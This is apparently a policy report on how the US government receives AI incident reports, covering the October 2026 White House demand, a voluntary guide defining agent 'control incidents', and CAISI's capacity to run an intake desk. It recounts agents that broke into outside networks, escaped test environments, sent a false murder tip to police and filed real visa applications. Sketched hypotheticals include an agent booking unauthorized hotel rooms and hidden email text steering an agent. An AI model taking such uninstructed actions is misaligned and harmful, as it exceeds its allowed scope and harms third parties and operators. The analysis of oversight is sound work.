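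The wiki shows that this is a practical problem. OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode but had said nothing publicly. It became known because the agents had left their messages on a public website whose history outsiders could read. An agent that misbehaves inside a private network leaves nothing for researchers to find, so there may be many such cases or hardly any.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the cases that companies do disclose. On July 29, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) was still waiting for key dates. It knew the exact dates of the attack only because Hugging Face had released them. OpenAI's full report came out on August 26, along with a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk. That investigation provided a real check on the models' behaviour, but not on the whole of the company's response.

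Members of Congress also had to ask for information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on July 31, concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Representative Greg Casar sent his own questions, and OpenAI replied on August 31, largely by pointing to material it had already published. Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had asked for.

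The think tank IAPS wrote in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that what policymakers learned would depend on voluntary disclosure, and listed questions for Congress to ask OpenAI. The August report later answered those about who first noticed the incident and when Hugging Face heard about it. IAPS also asked whether OpenAI had rules for reporting such incidents to the government and whether it had followed them. The published timeline of OpenAI's response covers its contacts with Hugging Face and other affected companies in some detail, but gives no date on which it told a federal agency.

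### Did anyone tell CAISI?

CAISI does not appear in the record of any of the five cases. The named American recipients are the FBI, the president's science adviser, the State Department, the Philadelphia police and the Super Intelligence Force. CAISI's evaluators may well have heard about the incidents in private, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements with the office and were probably in regular contact with them. OpenAI's "dozens" of agencies could also include CAISI, although it is not a regulator.

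If CAISI did hear about these incidents, nobody has said what it did with the information. Its testing program would probably not have made up for missing reports. CAISI may never have seen the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and NIST describes the agreements in terms of testing models before and after release. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and had been on sale since 2025. CAISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so it would have had little reason to check whether Haiku filled in forms it should have left alone.

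## Did the White House make incident reporting mandatory in October 2026?

The White House said in October 2026 that AI companies must report incidents, but it did not create a legal duty to do so. The demand came from a new task force that has no power to make rules, and it included no penalty. A week later, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published a voluntary guide that defined incidents much more clearly. In November, the task force reportedly asked federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that voluntarily report incidents.

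### The Super Intelligence Force and its first case

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday, October 4, a few days after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, government personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the head of research at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) that the Force had no statutory authority or budget.

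The White House AI task force's job was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not look like a new regulator. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the task force would have 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities.

The Force's first case came five days after the announcement, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the State Department. The Force responded on October 9 with a statement to Axios. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its central demand was that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving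 their models" and then act quickly to remedy any harm, as quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The Force added that it would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs.

The Force held its first official meeting on Thursday, October 15. The members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. They also asked Michael to build a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report, based on a White House account, that the members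 did not discuss any new laws or rules. By that account, they did not discuss making reporting mandatory, though the Force had called it an obligation six days earlier.

Gold writes that adopting the charter started the 120 days, so they end on February 12, 2027. The Force could recommend reporting rules in its report, but nobody has said that it must. Michael's system does not seem to have its own public deadline.

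There was little sign of a finished system by early December. Michael was still discussing protocols with companies in mid-November, and at the end of that month, according to Fischer and Presta, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. The deadlines the White House published on December 3 cover hiring auditors and forming internal teams, not reporting incidents to the government.

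### What the word "mandatory" lacks

A reporting rule is mandatory if a company breaks a law or a contract by ignoring it. Federal agencies normally make such rules under a statute and publish them in the Federal Register, usually after inviting public comment. The Force gave a statement to a news website. The phrase "national security" describes the subject of the obligation without identifying its legal source, and Aydogan's account mentions no statute.

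Eastland reads the statement as a sign that the administration is more willing to use current law. But current law contains no general reporting duty for AI developers, so relying on it would leave companies with only the duties they already had. A listed company, for example, would still have to tell investors about a material cyber incident, but wouldn't have to tell anyone about an agent that lied to a stranger.

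The Defense Production Act might have been a way around this. Biden used it in 2023 to demand safety test results, through a signed order that specified whom the Commerce Department should ask and for what. If the Force wanted to rely on the same power, I would expect a similar order or a formal demand to particular companies.

It is also unclear who has to comply. The Force addressed "all SI companies", and "super intelligence" officially covers whatever the federal statute defines as AI, so the phrase could include a start-up that sells spam filters. The Force presumably meant frontier developers. But suppose a hospital buys an agent from Larkfield, the invented company, and the agent deletes the surgery calendar. Larkfield, the SI company, may not know about the incident, and the hospital that does know isn't an SI company.

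The table compares the October 9 statement and the October 16 guide, using the six elements of a reporting rule.

| Element | The Force's statement | The voluntary guide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents involving their models", with no known definition | A defined control incident; near-misses have their own definition |
| Deadline | "Immediately", with no known starting point | Advice only |
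| Content | Nothing known | Evidence, logs and analysis that a developer could draw on for a report |
| Recipient | None named on October 9; Michael began designing a process on October 15 | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Protection for the reporter | None known in October; a recommendation to agencies in November | None that could bind a court |
| Consequence of silence | Unspecified | None |

"Immediately" is not much use without a starting point. Anthropic's notice to the police about the false murder tip came far too late if the delay is measured from the event. The delay was nine days if measured from discovery, which is not immediate either, though a company could reasonably spend some of that time finding out what had happened. Hoefer identifies at least three ways to measure the delay in this episode.

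The trigger, by contrast, could require far too many reports. Users constantly try to jailbreak popular models, and some succeed. If every successful jailbreak counts as an "incident involving their models", a large developer would have to notify the government constantly, and officials could easily miss the notice about a break-in at a waterworks supplier. Michael will have to set a threshold, which will probably matter more than the deadline.

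California's law, unlike the White House's demand, has deadlines, a recipient and fines. But state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. The White House's demand would cover that breach and almost any other incident, but it isn't law.

### How the government could punish silence anyway

If Larkfield's agent cancels forty hospital appointments and Larkfield tells nobody, the government may never find out. If it does, officials have several ways to impose consequences on the company, but none is a penalty for failing to report.

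Contracts are the most promising way to require reporting. The government can refuse to buy from companies that won't agree to report incidents, and those that agree would be contractually bound to do so. Michael's department already has a clause that requires contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. A similar clause for AI could define which incidents must be reported, set a deadline and name an office to receive the reports, without action by Congress. It would bind only companies that sell to the department, but most frontier developers probably want that business. Adding the clause to civilian contracts would normally require changing the government's general purchasing rules, which is slower.

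Investigations are another option. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR when Trump named him to the Force. It concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments, and in early October Stan expected formal demands for information within weeks. The FTC can enforce such demands in court, so it can obtain information that a company would prefer to withhold, but only after something has prompted it to investigate. Ferguson's roles as a leader of the Force and head of the FTC are also in tension, because the Force wants companies to be candid about their failures and the FTC might take them to court over what they say.

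The administration prefers to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, and Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. A company that expects to pay for damage has good reason to prevent it but much less reason to report it, because the report may prompt a lawsuit.

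The threat may also be weaker than it sounds. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and courts have few precedents for dividing blame between the company that built an agent and the customer who instructed it. Criminal law also has a gap because the main federal hacking statute, as Fischer and Presta explain, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorization. When an agent breaks in on its own, there may be no person who intended it.

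That leaves public pressure, which works only after someone outside the company learns of the incident. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. After discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI waited about a month to tell the Australian government. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Embarrassment probably improved both companies' habits, but too late to help anyone respond to those incidents.

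Trump has called the September accord "morally binding", which also describes the October demand fairly well. A frontier developer would be unwise to ignore the demand, especially after the government used export controls in June to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. But a company that has nothing to sell to the government, or that expects to keep an incident secret, can ignore it without breaking the law.

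### What the October guide counts as an incident

The guide came out on October 16, the day after the Force's first meeting. CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA wrote it for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They say it may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may exist to limit the task or to keep humans in charge. Several details make the definition better than it first looks:

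- "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it.
- The policies can be implicit. Anthropic's instructions to the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police didn't prohibit sending forms, so a definition limited to written rules might have missed the false tip.
- The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

A near-miss is an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. In medicine or aviation, a near-miss usually means nobody got hurt. Here, an event that hurts nobody can be a full incident, so near-misses are events from a step earlier, such as an agent looking for a way around a filter and not finding one.

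The guide also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers anything that actually or imminently endangers a system or its information without lawful authority, and violations of law or security policy. The table applies the two definitions to events at Larkfield.

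| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the company's model | No | Yes |
| An agent that should be attacking a copy of a router breaks into the manufacturer's real network | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with a company card, asked to compare hotel prices, books and pays for 30 rooms | Yes | Probably not |
| Hidden text in an email tells an agent to send out patient records, and it does | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
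| An agent tries to email a stranger, and a filter stops the message | Probably a near-miss | Probably not |

The hotel booking shows why the new category is useful. A security team might well conclude that it had nothing to investigate, because the agent had permission to use the card, nobody attacked anything, and every computer worked as it should. The guide gives similar examples, such as agents that make unauthorized financial transactions, contact outsiders or operate physical equipment in ways nobody approved. Hoefer puts Anthropic's visa applications in this group because the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but went to the real one when the practice form failed to load.

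The distinction also affects who should hear about an event. If someone steals Larkfield's model, the company needs investigators who can trace an intruder. If an agent books 30 rooms, the company needs people who can work out why the model did it and whether other customers' agents will do the same, which sounds a lot like the work of CAISI's evaluators.

Both definitions are much wider than CIRCIA's, the only one of the three that will carry a legal duty. The failed login with a stolen password, which CIRCIA leaves out, is probably a control incident under the guide. It is probably also a cybersecurity incident under NIST's definition, because trying a stolen password violates security policy even if the login fails.

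But the agencies have not described the new category consistently. In a press release on October 20, NSA (2026) said control incidents occur when agents take significant actions "with real-world impacts" that are outside the user's intent. According to the guide, the actions may or may not affect anyone outside, and the guide refers to the operator's controls, not the user's intent. An engineer who read only the press release could conclude that an escape inside the company's own network didn't count. In July, an event of that kind at OpenAI came a few days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

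### "Notify Government"

The guide's last stage, reporting, has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. Affected parties come first on the list, which makes sense because they are the ones who can cancel passwords and check their servers.

Under the guide, Hoefer writes, developers have channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about near-misses as well as incidents. This improves on Australia's public inbox, but it leaves no single agency as the recipient. NIST can study the model, the NSA knows the most about national security systems, and CISA can help victims who run critical infrastructure. A developer would often want all three to know, and may not be able to tell in the first hour which matters most.

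Developers also partly decide which events deserve a notice. The guide says that some of its practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but it leaves a common severity score to future work and advises each organization to set its own indicators and scoring until then. Larkfield might rate its failed login three out of ten and notify the government, while a rival also following the guide might rate an identical event one out of ten and not report it.

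The guide is more demanding about what developers should do internally. According to Hoefer, it says they should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did and analyze the root cause. The NSA says the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices. A developer that did all this but never sent anyone the resulting report would depart from good practice without breaking any rule.

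The guide and the Force's request also cover somewhat different incidents. Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks, which mostly fall outside the guide's definition of a control incident because a person is instructing the model to misbehave. If his system copies that definition, it will miss much of what the Force asked for. Otherwise, companies will have to classify the same events in two different ways.

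### The November recommendation on liability

In mid-November the Force reportedly changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that at a closed meeting the Force advised federal agencies to ease their cyber liability policies for the next 12 months to encourage companies to disclose critical security incidents voluntarily. Officials said the agencies' earlier standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. The agencies should set explicit limits on regulatory liability, possibly for longer than a year.

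Emergent, a software company that publishes AI news, bases its account on an unnamed administration official. It dates the recommendation to November 14, a Saturday, but places the meeting on a Thursday, which would have been November 12. I consider the general direction likely and the exact terms uncertain.

A law can protect companies that report incidents and still require them to report, as CIRCIA does, and companies tend to be franker when they have both the protection and the duty. But if the Force was trying to encourage voluntary disclosure, that is hard to reconcile with its description of reporting, five weeks earlier, as an obligation and not a voluntary step.

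The recommendation could still be useful. Suppose Larkfield advertised that its agents could never leave a hospital's network, and one of them did. The FTC can pursue companies for misleading claims about their safeguards, so Larkfield's lawyers would worry about describing the escape to any federal office. If the FTC promised in writing not to use such a report to seek a penalty, the lawyers would have one less reason to object to reporting it. Ferguson attended the meeting, so the FTC, the agency most likely to matter, was represented.

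But the Force can only advise, and each agency decides whether to follow the advice. Even an agency that follows it can limit only its own actions. If Larkfield's agent broke into a firm that makes software for waterworks, the firm could still sue, California could enforce its own reporting law, and the European Union's AI Office could open an investigation. It also isn't clear that a limit on "regulatory liability" would cover criminal charges.

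The 12 months also offer less protection than they seem to, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil fine. If an agency only pauses its enforcement, it could fine Larkfield in 2028 for an incident that the company reported in 2026. An explicit promise never to use a particular report would protect the company far more than a temporary pause.

Frontier developers may fear export controls more than fines. For a company whose income depends on selling its newest model, controls like those used in June could easily cost more than a civil penalty, and limits on liability would not obviously stop the government from using such controls again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department normally administers export controls, was among the officials who led the November discussions.

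### A recipient in practice, or several addressees?

Since October, the United States has arguably had a recipient for AI incident reports in practice. Before then, a company that found something alarming in its logs had no obvious office to tell. Now a senior official is building a reporting system, three agencies have invited notices, and the Force publicly answered Anthropic on the day it received the details. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their executives have met the officials in charge, an informal arrangement could work tolerably well for a while.

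Anthropic's case was easy, though, because the company had already contacted the State Department and the police, and it told the Force that the activity had stopped. Nobody had to decide which agency to alert. It would be harder if Larkfield's engineers discovered on a Friday evening that an agent had been inside the waterworks supplier's systems, and they didn't know what it had changed. They could call Michael's office, but his assignment is to design a process, not to receive reports. They could fill in CISA's form, which already works and suits a break-in, but it would suit the 30 hotel rooms badly. They could also write to the NSA or to the evaluators they know at CAISI. If they contacted all four, each could reasonably assume that one of the others was handling it.

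CAISI's role is also uncertain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI learned of an incident, the White House might therefore learn of it too, but through a personal connection rather than a procedure that a company could rely on.

FMF's slides for NIST's workshop defined incident reporting as a formal notification to a "designated government body", but no agency has that designation for AI incidents in general. As of early December, there is a request with several addressees and nobody responsible for it, so "request" is a more accurate word than "mandatory".

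Michael could change that fairly quickly by naming one office, giving it staff and getting the other agencies to forward what they receive. The task force has no budget, so an existing agency would have to pay for the office, and a later president could drop it. The Defense Department, where Michael works, would be an odd place to report a false murder tip or a canceled hospital appointment, and a foreign company whose servers an American AI agent had broken into might hesitate to share its evidence with the Pentagon.

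## Does CAISI have the staff, money and independence to run an intake desk?

CAISI could not staff an intake desk around the clock on its current budget without cutting into its testing. A modest desk would take a fifth to a quarter of its $10 million annual budget. CAISI has also had no permanent director since July, and its officials now report informally to the White House. But it has staff who understand frontier models and already work with the companies that build them.

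### A $10 million office

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the models it tests had become far more capable. ABC News put the allocation at about one-eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

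Some accounts put CAISI's total budget at about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reaches that figure by adding half of a $10 million loan that CAISI received from a federal technology fund across fiscal 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the same total and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The loan covered only those two years, so unless something has replaced it, CAISI has had less to spend since October 1 than during the summer's incidents.

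CAISI may get more money. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, mainly to test frontier models faster and do more work on Chinese ones. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. ABC News was still reporting $10 million in November, so neither increase seems to have reached the office.

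IFP estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do every task given to it in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's statement. Those tasks don't include receiving incident reports, so an intake desk would add to the cost. IFP also estimated that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million, close to the White House request. On that budget, CAISI could not afford to work AI-specific incident response into industry standards, let alone run an intake desk.

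### What the staff are hired to do

CAISI's exact headcount is unclear, but Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. In its cost model, IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 28, with nothing left for computing time. Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number somewhat.

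Those jobs have not been very secure. In February 2025, the administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Fortune, 2025). CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, which made them the easiest to dismiss (Axios, 2025). The office survived, but ABC News reported this November that it had lost staff.

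The remaining staff mostly test models. CyberScoop describes work on whether models can hack or help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to help carry out the Action Plan as federal employees or through arrangements such as guest research posts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector and he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty".

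A tour of duty suits a researcher who spends two years building a test for cyberattacks, but an intake desk needs people who stay longer, because a good duty officer has read hundreds of reports and can tell when one is incomplete. CAISI would have to hire different people for the desk, probably from emergency operations centers or companies' security teams. They are also hard to find, but CAISI wouldn't have to outbid OpenAI for them.

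### What a desk would cost

By this report's own illustrative estimate, an intake desk with two people always on duty, so that one can talk to the developer while the other calls CISA, would need about 10 employees. After holidays, leave, illness and training, a full-time employee works about 1,750 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping each of the two seats filled takes about 5 people.

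Ten people at $200,000 to $250,000 each, including overhead, cost $2.0 million to $2.5 million. If overhead adds 80% to pay, as in IFP's model, salaries would be roughly $110,000 to $140,000. The table compares this desk with some alternatives.

| Desk | Staff | Annual cost | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in office hours, evaluators on call at night | 3 | $0.6–0.75 million | 6–7.5% |
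| One person at all hours | 5 | $1.0–1.25 million | 10–12.5% |
| Two people at all hours | 10 | $2.0–2.5 million | 20–25% |
| Two people at all hours, at IFP's rate for technical staff | 10 | $3.5 million | 35% |

These figures exclude the cost of investigating incidents, building a secure system for the reports, and having lawyers decide who may see them. If CAISI received the $27 million the White House requested, the two-person desk would take 7% to 9% of its budget, a share that is much easier to defend.

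The cheapest version, which would put existing evaluators on call, deserves serious consideration because there are only a handful of frontier developers and most nights would bring no calls. But the evaluators would come from a staff of perhaps 30 or 40 who specialize in different subjects. If four of them understood how agents break out of test networks, each would be on call every fourth week, on top of a job they took to do research, and some would leave.

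Money is probably not the main obstacle. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over most of it. A $2.5 million desk would use less than a quarter of 1% of that account. A NIST director could probably pay for the desk without waiting for Congress, if willing to defend the decision to the NIST laboratories that would lose the money.

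### Three heads in four months

CAISI has not kept a leader long enough to make that case. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start. ABC News describes this as a firing. Transformer reports that the White House intervened four days into Burns's tenure, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic.

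Accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but if Transformer is right about the motive, that motive is a bad sign for incident reporting. CAISI has to work closely with Anthropic, and any recipient of incident reports has to treat all companies' reports alike.

The replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on July 20 but gave no public explanation. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI, according to MeriTalk. ABC News reported in November that the office still had no permanent leader.

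An acting head can keep a testing program going, since the evaluators know their work and new models keep arriving with or without a director. Setting up an intake desk is harder because someone has to agree with CISA on who calls the victim, persuade companies that their reports are safe, and decide when to issue a warning over a developer's objections. Raman could do all of this, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

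### The halt in published evaluations

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI that ABC News asked in November.

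The halt was not complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its developer released on June 16, several days after the reports of the order. CAISI can evidently still publish assessments of Chinese models, but it is less clear when it will next be able to publish one of an American model.

Detailed test results can help attackers, which is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but it doesn't apply to most of what a recipient of incident reports would want to publish. For example, a warning that agents have been picking up passwords from public code helps every company that runs agents, and it needn't name a model or describe an attack. Officials used to withholding test results might withhold such warnings too.

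Recent White House practice gives some grounds for that worry. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, is also one of the two officials who now help run CAISI.

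### Closer to the White House

Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. By October 12, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

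A month later, ABC News described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether the three have physically moved, or whose instructions they would follow if Lutnick and Kratsios disagreed.

Critics fear that the White House could politicize the office's judgments on topics like cybersecurity and bioweapons, and soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The treatment of Burns and the halt in publication give some basis for these fears.

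Others think that being near the president would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They can argue that independence is of little use if nobody consults the office, and point to how little CAISI mattered when it was further away. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government's export controls took the model off the market in June, and that the results had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders whom the president listens to made that decision among themselves.

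The British institute's experience suggests that such a body can be close to political leaders and still do useful work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers have credited it in published reports with finding several vulnerabilities in their models. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but its budget does not depend on a patron as CAISI's might.

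I find the case for influence fairly convincing for testing, because a test result is of little use if no decision-maker reads it. The funding argument is weaker so far. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". But about seven months after Lutnick's invitation the allocation was the same, though budgets move slowly.

For incident reports, the critics have the better case. If Larkfield, the invented company, reports that its agent has broken into a waterworks supplier, its lawyers will want to know who else reads the report. They can't find out if the reporting line is informal, because no document specifies what CAISI's officials pass on. They would have to guess that the report reaches people who help decide which models may be sold. A written rule could limit what officials pass to their superiors and when, but as far as is publicly known, CAISI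 has no such rule.

### How NIST ran its vulnerability database

NIST has run a similar public service continuously since 2005. The National Vulnerability Database is a free catalog of known flaws in software and hardware. Researchers and vendors report flaws through a separate program that CISA sponsors, and each new record reaches the database within about an hour. NIST's analysts then add a severity score, a list of affected products and other details, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. The database had about 300,000 users in one month this spring.

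In February 2024 the analysis almost stopped. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces this to two problems that NIST could have seen coming:

- Contractors did nearly all the analysis, and their contract lapsed. NIST had known since July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, because a larger company had bought it and the contract was for small businesses. A new contract began in May 2024, and the new analysts weren't fully trained until November.
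- CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the database's funding, and did not renew its support. The NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money and cited competing priorities. NIST's leaders transferred funds more than a month after the work had stopped.

The backlog was about 13,000 flaws at the start of June 2024. NIST publicly promised to clear it by the end of September, which required processing about 6,200 a month. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000, and NIST had no strategic plan for the database.

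Coordination with CISA was also poor. In May 2024, CISA started its own program to add details to the same records and invited NIST to announce it jointly, but NIST did not take part. Both programs used the same contractor, yet the two agencies duplicated each other's work on flaws at least 21,000 times over the next year and a half. The inspector general considered one weekday a reasonable time to analyze flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, but NIST took longer in 34% of the cases tested.

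NIST accepted all six recommendations but called the evaluation unfair. Its lawyers argued that the inspector general had not considered NIST's legal obligations or the surge in reported flaws that came with the rise of AI. Submissions did rise by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. CISA also found part of the work too slow and gave it up after a few months. But the surge doesn't explain the lapsed contract or the missing plan.

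On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It now prioritizes the flaws that pose the greatest risk, and it moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize the database for flaws that AI finds (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

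The inspector general had projected more than 60,000 new flaws for 2026, but the count passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Even at its record 2025 pace, NIST could have analyzed only about four in ten of those flaws.

The comparison with AI incidents has limits. A different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, runs the database. Its records are already public when they arrive, so staff don't have to keep a company's report confidential or contact officials at night. The table lists the problems that would be likely to recur with AI incident reports.

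| Problem at the database | Would it recur at an AI incident desk? |
|---|---|
| Reports grew faster than staff | Unlikely at first, with dozens of serious incidents a year. Much likelier if companies also had to report every near-miss. |
| Work stopped when a contract lapsed | Possible, because contractors are an obvious way for a small office to cover nights. |
| Another agency stopped paying | Possible if the desk relied on money from CISA or the Defense Department. |
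| Duplicate work with CISA | Likely, since the October guide invites notices to NIST, the NSA and CISA without putting one of them in charge. |
| No legal standard for the service | Likely unless Congress writes one. |

The last row matters most. No law specifies how NIST must run the database or what results it must produce, so when money ran short a manager could treat it as one priority among several. Most of a standards laboratory's projects can wait a month, but an intake desk can't. CAISI's officials would be under the same pressure to let it wait unless somebody outside the office had set a minimum level of service.

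### What CAISI would bring

CAISI's best asset is its technical staff, whom Transformer describes as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. If Larkfield sent in the logs of the agent that entered the waterworks supplier's servers, a CISA analyst could tell which machines were at risk. A CAISI evaluator would be better placed to judge whether the agent found the password by accident or searched for it, and whether the same model is likely to do this again at another customer, which could change who gets a warning on the first night.

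CAISI also has channels for handling sensitive reports. Its evaluators already test models in classified settings and meet experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, so if a model had helped someone with a nerve agent, the report could go to someone with a security clearance who knows the chemistry. A new civilian office would need many months to set up the same channels.

CAISI's contacts at the developers would also help. An engineer at one of the five companies with testing agreements may well know a CAISI evaluator and call them before the lawyers have finished a written notice. But these contacts don't extend to Meta or to smaller companies without an agreement, and because they belong to individuals, CAISI loses some of them whenever someone leaves.

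It is unclear how much the companies get from CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This may be due more to CAISI's size and the limits on what it can publish than to a lack of skill, given the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

Even allies of the president want to protect this expertise from politics. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress should give CAISI more money, more leverage over other agencies and a legal basis that protects its work from political turnover. An intake desk would need that protection even more than the testing program does, because reports of break-ins, unlike tests, can't wait for the next director.

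## Can a body without enforcement powers receive incident reports well?

A body without enforcement powers can receive incident reports well if another authority gives people a reason to file them. NASA has no power over airlines, yet it has collected reports from pilots for 50 years. Pilots file them partly because the FAA, which can suspend their licenses, is lenient with those who do. AI developers have no federal regulator like the FAA, so a recipient without enforcement powers would learn mostly what they chose to tell it.

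### The argument that it can't

The case against such a recipient has three premises:

1. Without a duty to report, companies will report too few incidents and describe them too favorably.
2. The recipient can't demand the facts that a company leaves out.
3. The recipient can't order anyone to act on what it learns.

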